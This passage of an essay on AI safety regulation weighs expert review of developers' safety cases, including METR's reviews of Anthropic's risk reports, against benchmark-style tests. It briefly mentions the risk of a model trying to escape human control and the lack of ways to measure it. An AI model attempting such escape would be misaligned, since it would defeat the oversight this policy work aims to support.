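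Expert review also suits a fast-changing field because reviewers can respond to a new kind of evidence before it has been validated. In its earlier review, which covered the risk of models automating research, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Under a fixed procedure, the reviewers would have had to reject the application or ignore what they knew.

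The drawback is that nobody knows how often the reviewers are wrong. METR's third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, though it found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the risk was low each time, three correct agreements provide no evidence that METR would recognise a dangerous case. A regulator could test reviewers in the same way as a benchmark, by giving them safety arguments with deliberate flaws and counting how many flaws they find.

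Outsiders may also be unable to check the reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

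*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the industry can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. But she thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too vague and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her argument counts against approving a benchmark for that risk now, but less against approving the biology screen, whose specific prediction a trial can prove wrong.

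The two approaches can work together. A score below the screening cut-off would support one claim in a developer's safety argument, that its model gives novices little help with biology, and the regulator could attach an estimated miss rate to that claim. Reviewers would then decide how much of the wider argument depends on it. No trial could play the same role for misalignment, so a regulator would have to rely much more on the reviewers' judgement.
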